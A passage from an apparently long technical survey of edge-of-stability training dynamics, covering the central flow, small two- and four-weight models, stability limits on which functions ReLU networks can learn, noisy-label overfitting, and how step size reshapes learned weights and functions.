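Together these conditions have a unique solution, which a computer can find by solving a semidefinite complementarity problem. If every eigenvalue is below 2/η, Σ is zero and the central flow is gradient flow. If the largest eigenvalue is at the threshold but gradient flow would lower it, Σ is again zero, and training leaves the edge. A formula that froze every eigenvalue at 2/η would prevent training from leaving the edge, and it might require a negative variance.

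In a Vision Transformer (an image classifier built from the same components as language models) trained at η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Later, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the oscillations looked erratic, but the central flow still accurately predicted their average squared size in each of the three directions.

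### How well the average path fits

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow side by side on six architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They trained three image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence models on an artificial sorting task. The weights under gradient descent generally stayed close to those under the central flow, and much closer than to those under gradient flow. The networks' predictions generally agreed too, whereas gradient flow led to different predictions. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss, which is the loss at the average weights plus 1/η times the total variance of the oscillations.

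An older correction to gradient flow penalises the squared length of the gradient. In tests, it approximated gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability.

The central flow is less accurate at large step sizes η. In one convolutional network, its error accumulated faster as η increased, and at larger step sizes its output for a test image differed visibly from that of gradient descent, although the loss curves still matched. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverged partway through training, which the central flow never does. So the ceiling on sharpness does not guarantee that gradient descent will avoid diverging when η is arbitrarily large.

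Other errors come from the shape of the loss. The derivation leaves out terms beyond third derivatives, which in some networks makes the predicted variance slightly wrong, and the error builds up over a long run. Very large spikes during training can also throw the weights off the predicted path. Cohen and colleagues saw both problems more often with cross-entropy than with squared error, and have no satisfactory explanation. The kinks in ReLU units also undermine the Taylor expansion. When Cohen and colleagues gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, the approximation got worse for both the weights and the network's outputs.

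The derivation is also informal. It treats everything else as fixed while averaging over the oscillation, and it relies on experiments instead of proven error bounds. Those experiments used small networks, because computing the central flow requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvectors and of how their eigenvalues change. Nobody has checked the central flow on larger networks at comparable precision, though there is no particular reason to think they behave differently.

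### Letting the oscillation evolve

The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η once it gets there. Gradient descent overshoots first, because the oscillation takes time to grow. For a short while after training reaches the edge, the central flow can approximate gradient descent worse than gradient flow does, because the central flow has already begun to lower the sharpness and gradient descent has not.

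Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models this delay by giving the size of the oscillation its own equation:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

The midpoint of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and the direction of oscillation turns towards the top eigenvector. Feedback makes the sharpness settle at 2/η, after an overshoot and several smaller swings like those in real training runs, although nothing in the equations forces it to stay there. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, both flows matched the loss curve of gradient descent, and in weight space they were closer to each other than to gradient descent. The delay therefore seems to matter mainly when training first reaches the edge of stability, and much less for the path afterwards.

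The model also suggests ways to make the onset smoother. During a long stable phase, the equation would shrink x almost to zero, as in the last row of the numerical example, so Marion sets a minimum size for x to represent rounding errors and other small disturbances. Raising this minimum in simulations of a small network reduced the overshoot and the accompanying spike in the loss, and left later training unchanged. Dividing each step of the simulation into eight smaller ones, with the threshold still at 2/η, suppressed the spike without preventing stabilization. No one has yet rigorously proved that the feedback works in these equations.

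### Sharpness that keeps falling

Plain gradient descent can settle at a stable minimum, which ends the push towards lower sharpness. Arora and colleagues study two variants in which the push continues. The first, normalised gradient descent, takes steps of length η however small the gradient is. The second applies ordinary gradient descent to √L. Near a minimum where L looks like b², √L looks like |b|, which has a kink at zero, so the steps do not shrink there either. In both variants, the weights keep jumping across the valley floor, and each jump pushes them towards a flatter part of it.

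Arora and colleagues prove that for small η the weights first follow gradient flow to the set of zero-loss solutions, in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and then drift along that set for a number of steps proportional to 1/η². As η goes to zero, the drift approaches a gradient flow that lowers the logarithm of the sharpness for normalised gradient descent, and the sharpness itself for gradient descent on √L. So even with a tiny step size, if training continues for long enough, the final solution can be far from where gradient flow would stop.

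The proof requires the zero-loss solutions to form a smooth surface, with the loss curving upwards in every direction away from it, and the Hessian to have a single largest eigenvalue at every point of that surface. It also requires occasional random nudges of size around η¹⁰⁰ and a mild condition on the weights at the start of the drift. The nudges are a technical device, and the predictions held in experiments without them. The theorem does not apply to plain gradient descent on L, so it doesn't predict how flat a solution an ordinary training run will reach. But it proves that oscillation alone, without minibatch noise, can select flatter solutions.

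### A conservation law for curvature

Litman reaches the number 2/η without expanding the loss around a point. His starting point is a function of two successive weight settings, which he calls the edge coupling:

L(v) + L(w) − ‖v − w‖²/(2η).

Setting its derivative with respect to v to zero gives w = v − η∇L(v), which is the gradient descent update. From this function he derives his exact counterpart to the descent lemma, in which r is an average of the curvature along the step. Adding up that formula over a whole run gives

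Σ ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2(L_start − L_end),

where d is the step and the sum covers all steps. Let E be the sum of ‖d‖², the total squared length of the steps. Dividing by E shows that the average of r, with long steps counting for more, equals 2/η minus 2(L_start − L_end)/E. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if E becomes large, the average curvature along the steps must come close to 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a total fall in loss of 2, the average is 160 if E is 0.1 and 196 if E is 1.

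Litman presents this as explaining why training is forced to the threshold from any starting point, which the local analysis of self-stabilization does not explain. The result is exact and assumes very little about the loss, but it depends on E becoming large. On a quadratic with curvature 50 and the same η, the steps shrink quickly, E stays small and r is 50 at every step. The identity still holds, but training never gets near the edge. A large E means the weights keep taking long steps while the loss changes little overall, which is already a sign of oscillation. The argument therefore shows where the curvature must be if the oscillation persists, but not that a network will start to oscillate.

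Litman's account of why training does not diverge has a similar gap. If the curvature along the step stayed above the threshold by a fixed margin, the steps would grow geometrically, which is impossible if the weights stay in a bounded region. The argument does not explain why they stay there, but self-stabilization gives a reason. Litman also notes that his theorems do not predict how long training spends near 2/η or how the loss falls during that time.

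### The missing half of the balance

The edge of stability depends on an upward pressure α and a restoring force proportional to β. On a quadratic loss the sharpness is the same everywhere, so both are zero and nothing stops the oscillation from growing. On the floor of the valley (1 + a²)b², away from its widest point, β is positive but α is zero. If gradient descent starts near such a point with sharpness above 2/η, it goes through one burst of oscillation, then settles where the sharpness is below 2/η and stays there. The sharpness returns to 2/η repeatedly only if α is also positive.

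The restoring force follows from a Taylor expansion of any sufficiently smooth loss, but the expansion doesn't determine the sign of α. Cohen and colleagues measure α at the current weights and describe progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained. Their analysis treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't show which layers or features of the data make the sharpness rise. Given a network's loss and its derivatives, the central flow can predict how a change in step size will alter the path of training. No comparable theory can yet predict, from the architecture and data alone, whether training will reach the edge of stability.

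## Small models in which the selected solutions can be calculated

For a model with only two weights, we can calculate which solutions each step size allows and where gradient descent ends up. The loss is

L(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)²,

where x and y are both weights. This is the two-weight network from the first section with 1 as the correct answer instead of 6. The minima form the curve xy = 1, and the sharpness at a minimum is x² + y². We only need the half of the curve where both weights are positive, because the other half is its mirror image.

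### The product of two weights

The flattest minimum is (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. As we move along the curve in either direction, one weight grows, the other shrinks, and the sharpness rises without limit. Since y = 1/x on the curve, a minimum is stable when x² + 1/x² ≤ 2/η, which means that x² lies between 1/η − √(1/η² − 1) and 1/η + √(1/η² − 1).

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Stable minima |
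|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | x from 0.16 to 6.32 |
| 0.2 | 10 | x from 0.32 to 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | x from 0.52 to 1.93 |
| 1 | 2 | only x = 1 |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

Gradient flow changes x at the rate (1 − xy)y and y at the rate (1 − xy)x, so x² and y² both change at the rate 2(1 − xy)xy and their difference stays constant. If x² − y² is C at the start, gradient flow ends at a minimum with sharpness √(C² + 4), so a large C leads to a sharp minimum.

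Finite steps do not conserve the difference. One step of gradient descent changes it as follows:

x² − y² → (1 − η²(1 − xy)²)(x² − y²).

When η|1 − xy| is below 1, each step brings the two weights closer together in size, which lowers the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from there. The reduction depends on the square of the error 1 − xy, so it is negligible when the error is small and shrinking but adds up if the weights oscillate.

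Suppose training starts at x = 2.2 and y = 0.45, where the product is 0.99. Gradient flow from this point ends at a sharpness of 5.05. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 ends at almost the same point, because the threshold for that step size is 10. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so the nearby minimum is unstable. The error changes sign and grows by about half at every step, until the product swings from 1.77 at step 11 to 0.02 at step 12. By then x² − y² is falling quickly. The weights soon converge to about (1.58, 0.63), where the sharpness is 2.89.

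As in the first section's example, every minimum gives the same product, so the step size affects which weights gradient descent reaches but not the function they compute. The run with η = 0.5 stops at a sharpness well below its threshold of 4. In larger networks the sharpness hovers near the threshold, but nothing in this loss makes it do so. The volume around each part of the curve is calculated in a later section.

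### Losses that end close to the threshold

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, asked what a small model needs in order to end near 2/η. They first confirmed that the product of two weights does not do so from any region of starting points. Then they used a product of four weights,

L = ½(1 − xyzw)²,

and started training with z = x and w = y, so that only two numbers vary. They proved that for small η, gradient descent from a wide region of starting points converges to a minimum whose sharpness is between 2/η − (20/3)η and 2/η. The proof requires η to be below one eight-millionth, but the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on that. In simulations with η = 0.2, many starting points led to a sharpness within 0.1 of the threshold, which is 10.

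To see where the extra weights make a difference, Zhu and colleagues follow two quantities over pairs of steps, so that the alternating sign drops out. Let b be the error xy − 1. Let a be the amount by which √(x² − y²) exceeds its value at the minimum with sharpness exactly 2/η, so a is positive when the weights are on the sharp side of the threshold. Near that minimum, two steps change a and b approximately as follows:

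a → a − 4η^(3/2)·b²,

b → b + 8√η·ab − 16b³.

While a is positive, the term 8√η·ab makes the oscillation grow, and the term −16b³ limits the growth. The two terms balance when b² = ½√η·a. The oscillation also slowly lowers a, and b shrinks with it. The oscillation has almost died out by the time the sharpness reaches the threshold, so the weights settle just past the threshold.

With two weights, the b³ term is missing, so the oscillation grows until the sharpness falls below the threshold. It then carries the weights far into the stable region before dying out. The path of a and b is roughly an ellipse centred on the threshold, so a sharper starting point leads to a flatter minimum. In the run with η = 0.5, the nearby minimum was 1.05 above the threshold and the final one was 1.11 below it.

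These calculations hold near the threshold, but further from it even the four-weight model is hard to predict. The boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is a fractal, and runs that start near this boundary oscillate chaotically before settling into the regular pattern.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, gives a test that covers both models and many others. Take any loss of the form h(xy), where h is a smooth function of the product with a minimum at which h″ is positive. Calculate

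A = 3(h‴)² − h″·h⁗

at that minimum. Gan calls this quantity the product-stability of h. If A is positive, and training starts near the minimum with a sharpness slightly above the threshold, then for small η the final sharpness is

2/η − 3(h″)⁴η/A,

plus smaller terms. The four-weight loss corresponds to h(z) = ¼(1 − z²)², for which h″ = 2, h‴ = 6 and h⁗ = 6 at z = 1. This gives A = 96 and a final sharpness of about 2/η − η/2, or 9.9 at η = 0.2. For ordinary squared error, h‴ and h⁗ are both zero. A is then zero as well, and the result doesn't apply.

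A matters because the output z = xy behaves much as if gradient descent were acting on h directly, with step size η(x² + y²). When this effective step size is slightly too large for h and A is positive, the output settles into a steady alternation between two values, one on each side of the minimum. Each jump also shrinks x² − y² slightly, which reduces the effective step size. The two values move closer together and meet when the sharpness is just below 2/η. With squared error, no such steady alternation exists close to the minimum.

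Gan also proves that A is positive everywhere for two-class cross-entropy. The result about final sharpness holds only if the loss has a minimum at a finite output. Cross-entropy has one only when the labels are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't cover labels of exactly 0 or 1.

Both papers compare their small models with real networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars with η = 0.01. Its final sharpness was 199.97, just below the threshold of 200, and its path near the end fitted a parabola, as the balance between a and b² predicts. Gan trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 pictures and calculated a version of A for many weights. This quantity was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around the threshold. The agreement is suggestive, but both analyses start near the threshold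 and leave out progressive sharpening, so they don't explain how a network gets there.

### A bias that moves only at large step sizes

In a related model, the same oscillation can affect what a network computes. A ReLU unit with input x and bias b outputs x + b when this is positive and zero otherwise. If b is negative, the unit outputs zero for every input smaller than −b. Such a threshold neuron is useful when a few inputs carry a strong signal and the rest only noise, because it lets the signal through and blocks most of the noise.

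In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023), Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues analysed simplified two-layer ReLU networks on data of this kind. They proved that gradient descent fails to learn threshold-like neurons when the step size is below a critical value.

A simpler loss shows why this happens. Let G(b) be the average output of a unit with bias b, let a be the weight on that output, and let the loss be h(a·G(b)), where h has its minimum at zero. Every point with a = 0 is a minimum, whatever the value of b, and the sharpness there is h″(0)·G(b)². With a small step size and a small initial a, a shrinks to zero and b hardly moves. If the step size η is larger than 2 divided by the sharpness at the initial bias, a cannot settle at zero. Instead, it oscillates and pushes b down until G(b) is small enough for the minimum to be stable. All the minima of this loss give the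 same output, but in a full network other weights carry the signal through the same units, so a lower bias changes the function.

This result describes where training goes, which a stability condition cannot do. It also depends on the details of the network and the data. Gan shows that if h is smooth enough, Ahn and colleagues' condition on h implies a positive A, so their models belong to the same family as the four-weight product.

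### Which functions are too sharp

A more general approach is to ask which functions have no stable minimum at all. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, answered this question for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input:

f(x) = Σ vᵢ·σ(wᵢx + bᵢ) + c,

where σ is the ReLU function. The graph of f consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. Unit i produces a kink at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, where the slope changes by |vᵢwᵢ|. If the network has enough units, infinitely many such graphs pass through all the training points, some nearly straight and others very jagged.

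Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error, the network fits the data perfectly, and no kink falls exactly on a training input. Mulayoff and colleagues prove that f can be stable at step size η only if

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

Since f is linear between its kinks, the integral is a sum over the kinks of the change in slope times the value of g there. The weight function g depends only on the training inputs. It is zero outside their range, and at a kink t within the range it is the smaller of two values, one computed from the inputs to the right of t and the other from the inputs to the left. The right-hand value is p²·s·√(1 + m²), where p is the share of inputs to the right of t, s is their average distance from t, and m is their mean. The left-hand value uses the same formula with the inputs to the left of t.

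As η grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so the set of stable functions loses its most jagged members. At η = 2 it reaches zero, and only functions without any kinks inside the data are left. The limit also depends heavily on where a kink is. For a large number of inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, these are the greatest changes of slope that a single kink can have:

| Position of the kink | g | Limit at η = 0.1 | Limit at η = 0.5 |
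|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | about 55,000 | 8,700 |

A step size of 0.5 therefore rules out sharp bends in the middle of the data, but it allows almost any bend near the edges and sets no limit on bends beyond the last data point.

### Where the inequality comes from

When the network fits every training point, the Hessian is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ over the training inputs, where ∇f(xⱼ) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average of these vectors, which we can calculate.

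The output bias c has a derivative of 1 at every input, so it contributes 1. Take a hidden unit that is active to the right of its kink, with input weight w, bias b and output weight v. The average derivative with respect to v has size |w|ps. The averages with respect to w and b have sizes |vpm| and |vp|. Together they contribute

w²p²s² + v²p²(1 + m²).

A sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared, so this is at least 2|vw|·p²s√(1 + m²). That is twice the change of slope at the kink multiplied by the right-hand value in the definition of g. A unit that is active to the left gives the left-hand value in the same way. Adding up all the units, we get

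sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx.

At a stable minimum the sharpness is at most 2/η, and rearranging gives the theorem.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a well-known objection to explanations based on sharpness. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's input weight and bias by a positive number k and divide its output weight by k without changing the function. This multiplies the first term in the expression above by k² and divides the second by k², so a very large or very small k can make the sharpness as high as we like. Any function a ReLU network computes, however simple, therefore has weight settings too sharp for gradient descent to settle at. So the sharpness of one particular network by itself tells us little about its function.

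The objection works because rescaling can always raise the sharpness. But rescaling can't lower it without limit, because neither the product |vw| nor the lower bound of 1 + 2∫|f″|g depends on k. Similarly, for the product of two weights, x² + y² has no maximum on the curve xy = 1, but its minimum is 2.

Mulayoff and colleagues count a function as stable if at least one of its weight settings is stable, so their theorem excludes a function only when even its flattest weight setting is too sharp. This shows that the step size restricts functions as well as weights, at least in networks of this kind. However, Mulayoff and colleagues also note that in deep linear networks, minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp, so stability does not favour some of those functions over others.

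The theorem limits which solutions gradient descent can reach but doesn't determine which one training finds. At a small step size, gradient descent might reach a smooth function through an unnecessarily sharp setting of its weights, in which case we could infer little about the function from the limit on sharpness. Mulayoff and colleagues tested this by training a network from one initialization with a range of step sizes. Each run ended with a sharpness of almost exactly 2/η. They then calculated the sharpness of the flattest weight setting for each learned function. At large step sizes it was close to the actual sharpness, so rescaling the weights could have reduced the sharpness only slightly. The functions became smoother as η increased, and the smoothing was strongest in the middle of the data, as the theorem predicts.

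They also tripled the step size of a run that was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function that also fitted every point. Training continued from the same weights with and without the change, so the step size alone produced the difference between the two functions.

### More than one input

With several inputs, each ReLU unit folds the graph of f along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the theorem to this case. Write the network as Σ aᵢ·σ(uᵢ·x − tᵢ) + c, where each direction uᵢ has length 1. A stable network that fits the data must satisfy

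Σ |aᵢ| g(uᵢ, tᵢ) ≤ 1/η − ½,

where g is defined almost as before, from the training inputs on either side of the fold. In many cases the left-hand side is also a weighted integral of |Δf|, where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of f in each input direction.

A surprising consequence concerns depth. With enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded region. Nacson and colleagues prove that this is no longer true if the network must also be stable at a fixed step size. Their example is

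σ(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|),

with at least two inputs. For two inputs, its graph is a pyramid that stands on a flat plain. The folds of a one-hidden-layer network run across the whole input space, whereas the edges of the pyramid are short. If the training inputs surround the base of the pyramid, closer and closer approximations need folds whose weighted total grows without limit, and eventually this total exceeds 1/η − ½ for any fixed η. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly, at a minimum that is stable for a suitable step size. In an experiment, gradient descent did converge to it.

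So the step size and the architecture together determine which functions are available. A one-hidden-layer network can approximate the pyramid to any given accuracy if the step size is small enough, but greater accuracy may require a smaller step. Nacson and colleagues show that when the number of inputs is odd (a restriction made for technical convenience), one-hidden-layer networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function that fits the data while remaining stable at one fixed step size. They also give a condition that guarantees stability, whereas the earlier inequality could only rule it out.

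In a test on 100 random points with 20 inputs each, gradient descent again finished at a sharpness of 2/η, and the inequality's lower bound was close to the sharpness of the flattest weight setting. A second test used minibatches to train a network on 512 images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Larger step sizes gave smoother functions and better accuracy on new images. This task is easy, however, and the theorem does not cover accuracy.

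### Noisy labels

All the results so far assume a perfect fit to the training labels. Real labels contain errors, and a network that reproduces every error may do badly on new data. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for networks with a single input variable, a fixed step size makes such a fit impossible once there is enough data.

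In the paper's example, n inputs are evenly spaced, the true function is zero and the labels are pure noise of typical size σ. To pass through every label, f has to rise or fall by roughly σ over a distance proportional to 1/n, so its slopes are of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at most of the inputs, so the total change is of order σn². But stability limits the weighted total of these changes to 1/η − ½. For a fixed noise level, a function that fits all the labels can therefore be stable only if η is at most of order 1/n², however many units the network has.

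What does gradient descent find instead? Without a perfect fit, the Hessian contains an additional term that depends on the remaining errors. Qiao and colleagues bound this term and obtain

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + M√(2L),

where L is the training loss and M is the largest size of any input, or 1 if that is greater. The inequality holds at any weights where the loss has second derivatives and the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if training has not converged. With a small allowance for sharpness slightly above the threshold, it also covers a network that is still oscillating at the edge of stability.

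A function with a limited total change of slope can't fit much noise. Qiao and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between training error and error on new data goes to zero as n grows, in any interval where g stays above a fixed positive number. If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, and its weights are bounded, its squared error against the true function falls roughly as n^(−4/5). This is about the best rate any method can achieve for functions of this type. Kernel methods cannot do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. They include networks that stay so close to their initial weights that they behave like linear models.

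Qiao and colleagues assume that the network fits the labels well enough. They have not proved that gradient descent achieves this, although it did in their experiments over a wide range of step sizes. The assumption also explains why the largest step size is not the best. If η is too large, no stable function approximates the truth well. In their experiments, the error first fell and then rose as they increased η, much as it does when one strengthens an explicit penalty on complexity.

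### Neural shattering

The guarantee for one input variable does not cover the edges of the data, where g is close to zero. With one variable this is a minor exception, but with many, almost all of the data can be near an edge. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

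For a fold at distance t from the centre of the ball, g shrinks in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2) near the surface. Halving the distance between the fold and the surface makes g about 8 times smaller in one dimension and about 4,000 times smaller in ten, and the fold can be stronger by the same factor.

In a high-dimensional ball, a fold can also cut off small caps near the surface in a huge number of directions. Most caps contain only one or a few training points. A ReLU unit that is active only on such a cap can have very large weights and still add almost nothing to the sharpness. The network can therefore fit the noise in individual labels with separate units and remain stable. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the units break the dataset into small pieces.

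Stable solutions provably generalise in the limit of unlimited data. With n training examples and d input dimensions, the difference between training error and error on new data goes to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. But no method can guarantee an error below the order of n^(−2/(d+1)) for all the functions that the stability condition allows. If the error fell at exactly this rate, halving it would take about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 1,450 times as much in 20. Networks with small weights do not have this problem. For solutions that minimise the loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights (weight decay), the difference between the two errors shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

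The lower bound concerns the worst functions that stability allows, but it does not show that gradient descent reaches them. Gradient descent did reach such functions in experiments by Liang and colleagues, who trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around the threshold of about 2.2, and each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples while its weights stayed large. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise, and they describe the network as overfitting. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

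This comparison changes the step size and the penalty together, so we can't tell from it whether the large step size was better or worse than a small one. It does show that training at the edge of stability, with a step size close to 1, can still produce a badly overfitted network. It is less clear how far this applies to real data, because the theory covers networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball, and the function g takes a different, more complicated form for other distributions. Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks and less regular data to future work.

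## What changes in the learned network when the step size changes

A different step size might give a trained network different weights, a different function or a better function, and each of these claims needs separate evidence. In the product of two weights, a larger step size changed the weights but not the function. In the noisy-label experiment by Liang and colleagues, a network trained at the edge of stability with a large step size still fitted the noise.

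### Lower sharpness, larger weights

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent and compared the final weights. For each of more than a dozen combinations of network, dataset and loss function, they tried at least 20 step sizes, starting every run from the same initial weights and stopping it at the same training loss.

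The results changed at a critical step size of about 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path. Below this value, all runs ended with nearly the same sharpness and norm (the length of the weight vector). Above it, as the step size η increased, the final sharpness fell roughly in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose.

The larger norm matters because theorists often use a small norm to explain why networks work on new data. In some simple models, gradient flow from small initial weights provably finds a solution with nearly the smallest possible norm. A larger step size leads to a solution with a larger norm but lower sharpness. Matveev and colleagues found the same trade-off in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, and with several ways of measuring the norm. In some networks, though, the norm dipped just above the critical step size before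 it rose, and in some wide networks trained on handwritten digits it dipped and then stayed level.

This, together with the experiment in which Cohen and colleagues cut the step size mid-run, is strong evidence that the step size changes the weights. The evidence comes mostly from small networks, and the change is large only above the critical step size.

### Which examples the network learns faster

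Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, looked for an effect on the network's behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two branches. In the first, they kept the step size the same, and training stayed at the edge of stability. In the second, they halved the step size, which raised the threshold to 400 and kept training away from the edge until the sharpness reached that value.

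They compared the branches at equal gradient flow time, repeated the experiment with five random seeds and tracked four groups of 50 training images:

- **Inliers** are close to the average image of their class and have the correct label.
- **Boundary points** have the correct label, but their nearest neighbours are split about evenly between the two classes.
- **Input-outliers** have the correct label but lie far from their class average. Kwag and colleagues made them by taking images near the average and moving them away from the other class, by three times the difference between the two class averages.
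- **Output-outliers** are images near the class average with the wrong label.

Both groups of outliers learned faster on the branch that stayed at the edge. Inliers and boundary points learned faster on the branch with the halved step size.

The central flow suggests why. At the edge, the oscillation adds a push of −(α/β)∇S to the average path, where S is the sharpness. If ℓ is the average loss of a group, this push changes ℓ at the rate −(α/β)∇ℓ·∇S. The group benefits if ∇ℓ·∇S is positive, because the push that lowers the sharpness then also lowers the group's loss.

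Not every group can benefit, because the average of ∇ℓ·∇S over the training set is ∇L·∇S, or −α, which is negative whenever gradient flow would raise the sharpness. In the earlier example with −∇L = (3, 1) and ∇S = (2, 0), suppose that −∇ℓ is (7, 1) for half of the training examples and (−1, 1) for the other half. Under gradient flow, the loss of the first half falls at rate 22 and the loss of the second half rises at rate 2. At the edge, the weights move in the direction (0, 1) and both losses fall at rate 1. The second half benefits, but the loss of the first half falls much more slowly, and so does the total loss.

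Computing the sharpness gradient takes a lot of computation, so Kwag and colleagues mostly measured the squared cosine of the angle between each group's gradient and the top eigenvector of the Hessian. This is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Shortly after the run reached the edge, the median was 0.68 for input-outliers, 0.47 for output-outliers, 0.09 for boundary points and 0.02 for inliers. As a check, they also calculated ∇ℓ·∇S directly, and the two measures gave the same leading group at 77% of the checkpoints.

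### Two controls

Kwag and colleagues found that being far from the class average was not enough to make the network learn an image faster at the edge. They moved each image by the same distance as before but in its own random direction, perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. The alignment with the top eigenvector fell sharply, and the advantage largely disappeared. Gradients reinforce one another when all the images move in the same direction, but partly cancel when the images move in random directions.

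The second control used cross-entropy instead of squared error. The gradients of input-outliers still pointed along the top eigenvector, but they became very small once the network classified these images confidently. The advantage moved to the output-outliers, whose gradients stayed large because the network kept predicting the label the image suggested. So a group has the advantage only if its gradient aligns with the top eigenvector and doesn't vanish.

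Across all 10,000 training images, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and the alignment of its gradient with the top eigenvector was −0.11 during progressive sharpening and 0.39 at the edge of stability. It turned negative later in training, as typical images' gradients became more aligned with that eigenvector than those of unusual images. The correlation of 0.39 suggests that the constructed outliers exaggerate an effect that is also present in the natural variation among images, but it is only moderate, and it measures alignment, not how fast the network learns each image.

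Which group benefits depends on the data. With cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, boundary points were the furthest from their class averages and gained the most from staying at the edge. When Kwag and colleagues moved the input-outliers by ten times the difference between the averages instead of three, the input-outliers again gained the most.

### How far the result extends

The experiments used small networks and low-resolution images, and the clearest effects involved outliers that do not occur naturally. Some of the displaced images had pixel values outside the valid range. The trade-off also appeared with minibatches, momentum and other architectures, but the group that benefited sometimes changed; in a ResNet, it was mainly the images with wrong labels. Distance between raw pixels may matter less in networks that first turn an image into learned features.

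The effect was weaker with more classes. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, input-outliers did better at the edge, and every other group did better after training left it. With five or ten classes, every group, including input-outliers, did better after training left the edge. Kwag and colleagues suggest that with more classes several sharp directions compete, so a single eigenvector no longer describes what happens.

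The timing of the split also mattered. When the researchers split the run well after the sharpness had levelled off, the two branches ended up similar. They interpret this as a sign that the edge of stability had already shaped the network by then.

The two branches had different losses on the same images, so they must have computed different functions for at least part of training. The difference may not last, because one branch could learn the same things in a different order. Mulayoff and colleagues provide better evidence about the final function. They tripled the step size near one solution and ended at a smoother function that also fitted every point. The central flow experiments also support a lasting difference, since gradient descent and gradient flow led to different predictions.

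It is well established that the step size can change the function a small network learns. For networks with one hidden layer, there are also proofs that a large step size excludes some functions. Much less is known about how large the change is in networks of practical size.

### Whether the new function is better

Learning some examples faster is not always an improvement. The output-outliers have wrong labels, so a network that learns them faster is fitting errors.

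Kwag and colleagues ran two preliminary tests on new images, each with a single seed. The first measured accuracy on 50 boundary images of cats and dogs after small changes designed to cause errors. The branch at the edge did better when boundary points had dominated the top eigenvector during training, and worse when input-outliers had dominated it. The second test used new images displaced far from their class average, and the branch at the edge did better only when input-outliers had dominated. Both results fit the proposed mechanism. If further tests confirm them, the same change in step size can help or harm, depending on the training data and on what we want the network to do.

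Matveev and colleagues measured ordinary test error across their range of step sizes. The lowest error never came from a step size below the critical value, so some time at the edge of stability seems to help in these small tasks. But on 5,000 handwritten digits with squared error, the test error first fell and then clearly rose as η increased. They saw the same pattern more weakly on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy, but not with squared error.

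### A model in which the best step size is in the middle

A model with two weights shows how such a curve can arise. It belongs to the diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weight and the inputs do not mix. Here the output is

f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂,

and the loss is half the squared error on a single training example. At a solution, the sharpness is 4(x₁²w₁² + x₂²w₂²). Suppose that both inputs and the answer y are positive.

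The solution with the smallest norm puts all its weight on the larger input, where a small weight is enough to produce the right answer. The flattest solution puts all its weight on the smaller input, which makes the output less sensitive to changes in the weights. Matveev and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of positive inputs. Unless all the inputs are equal, the two solutions compute different functions.

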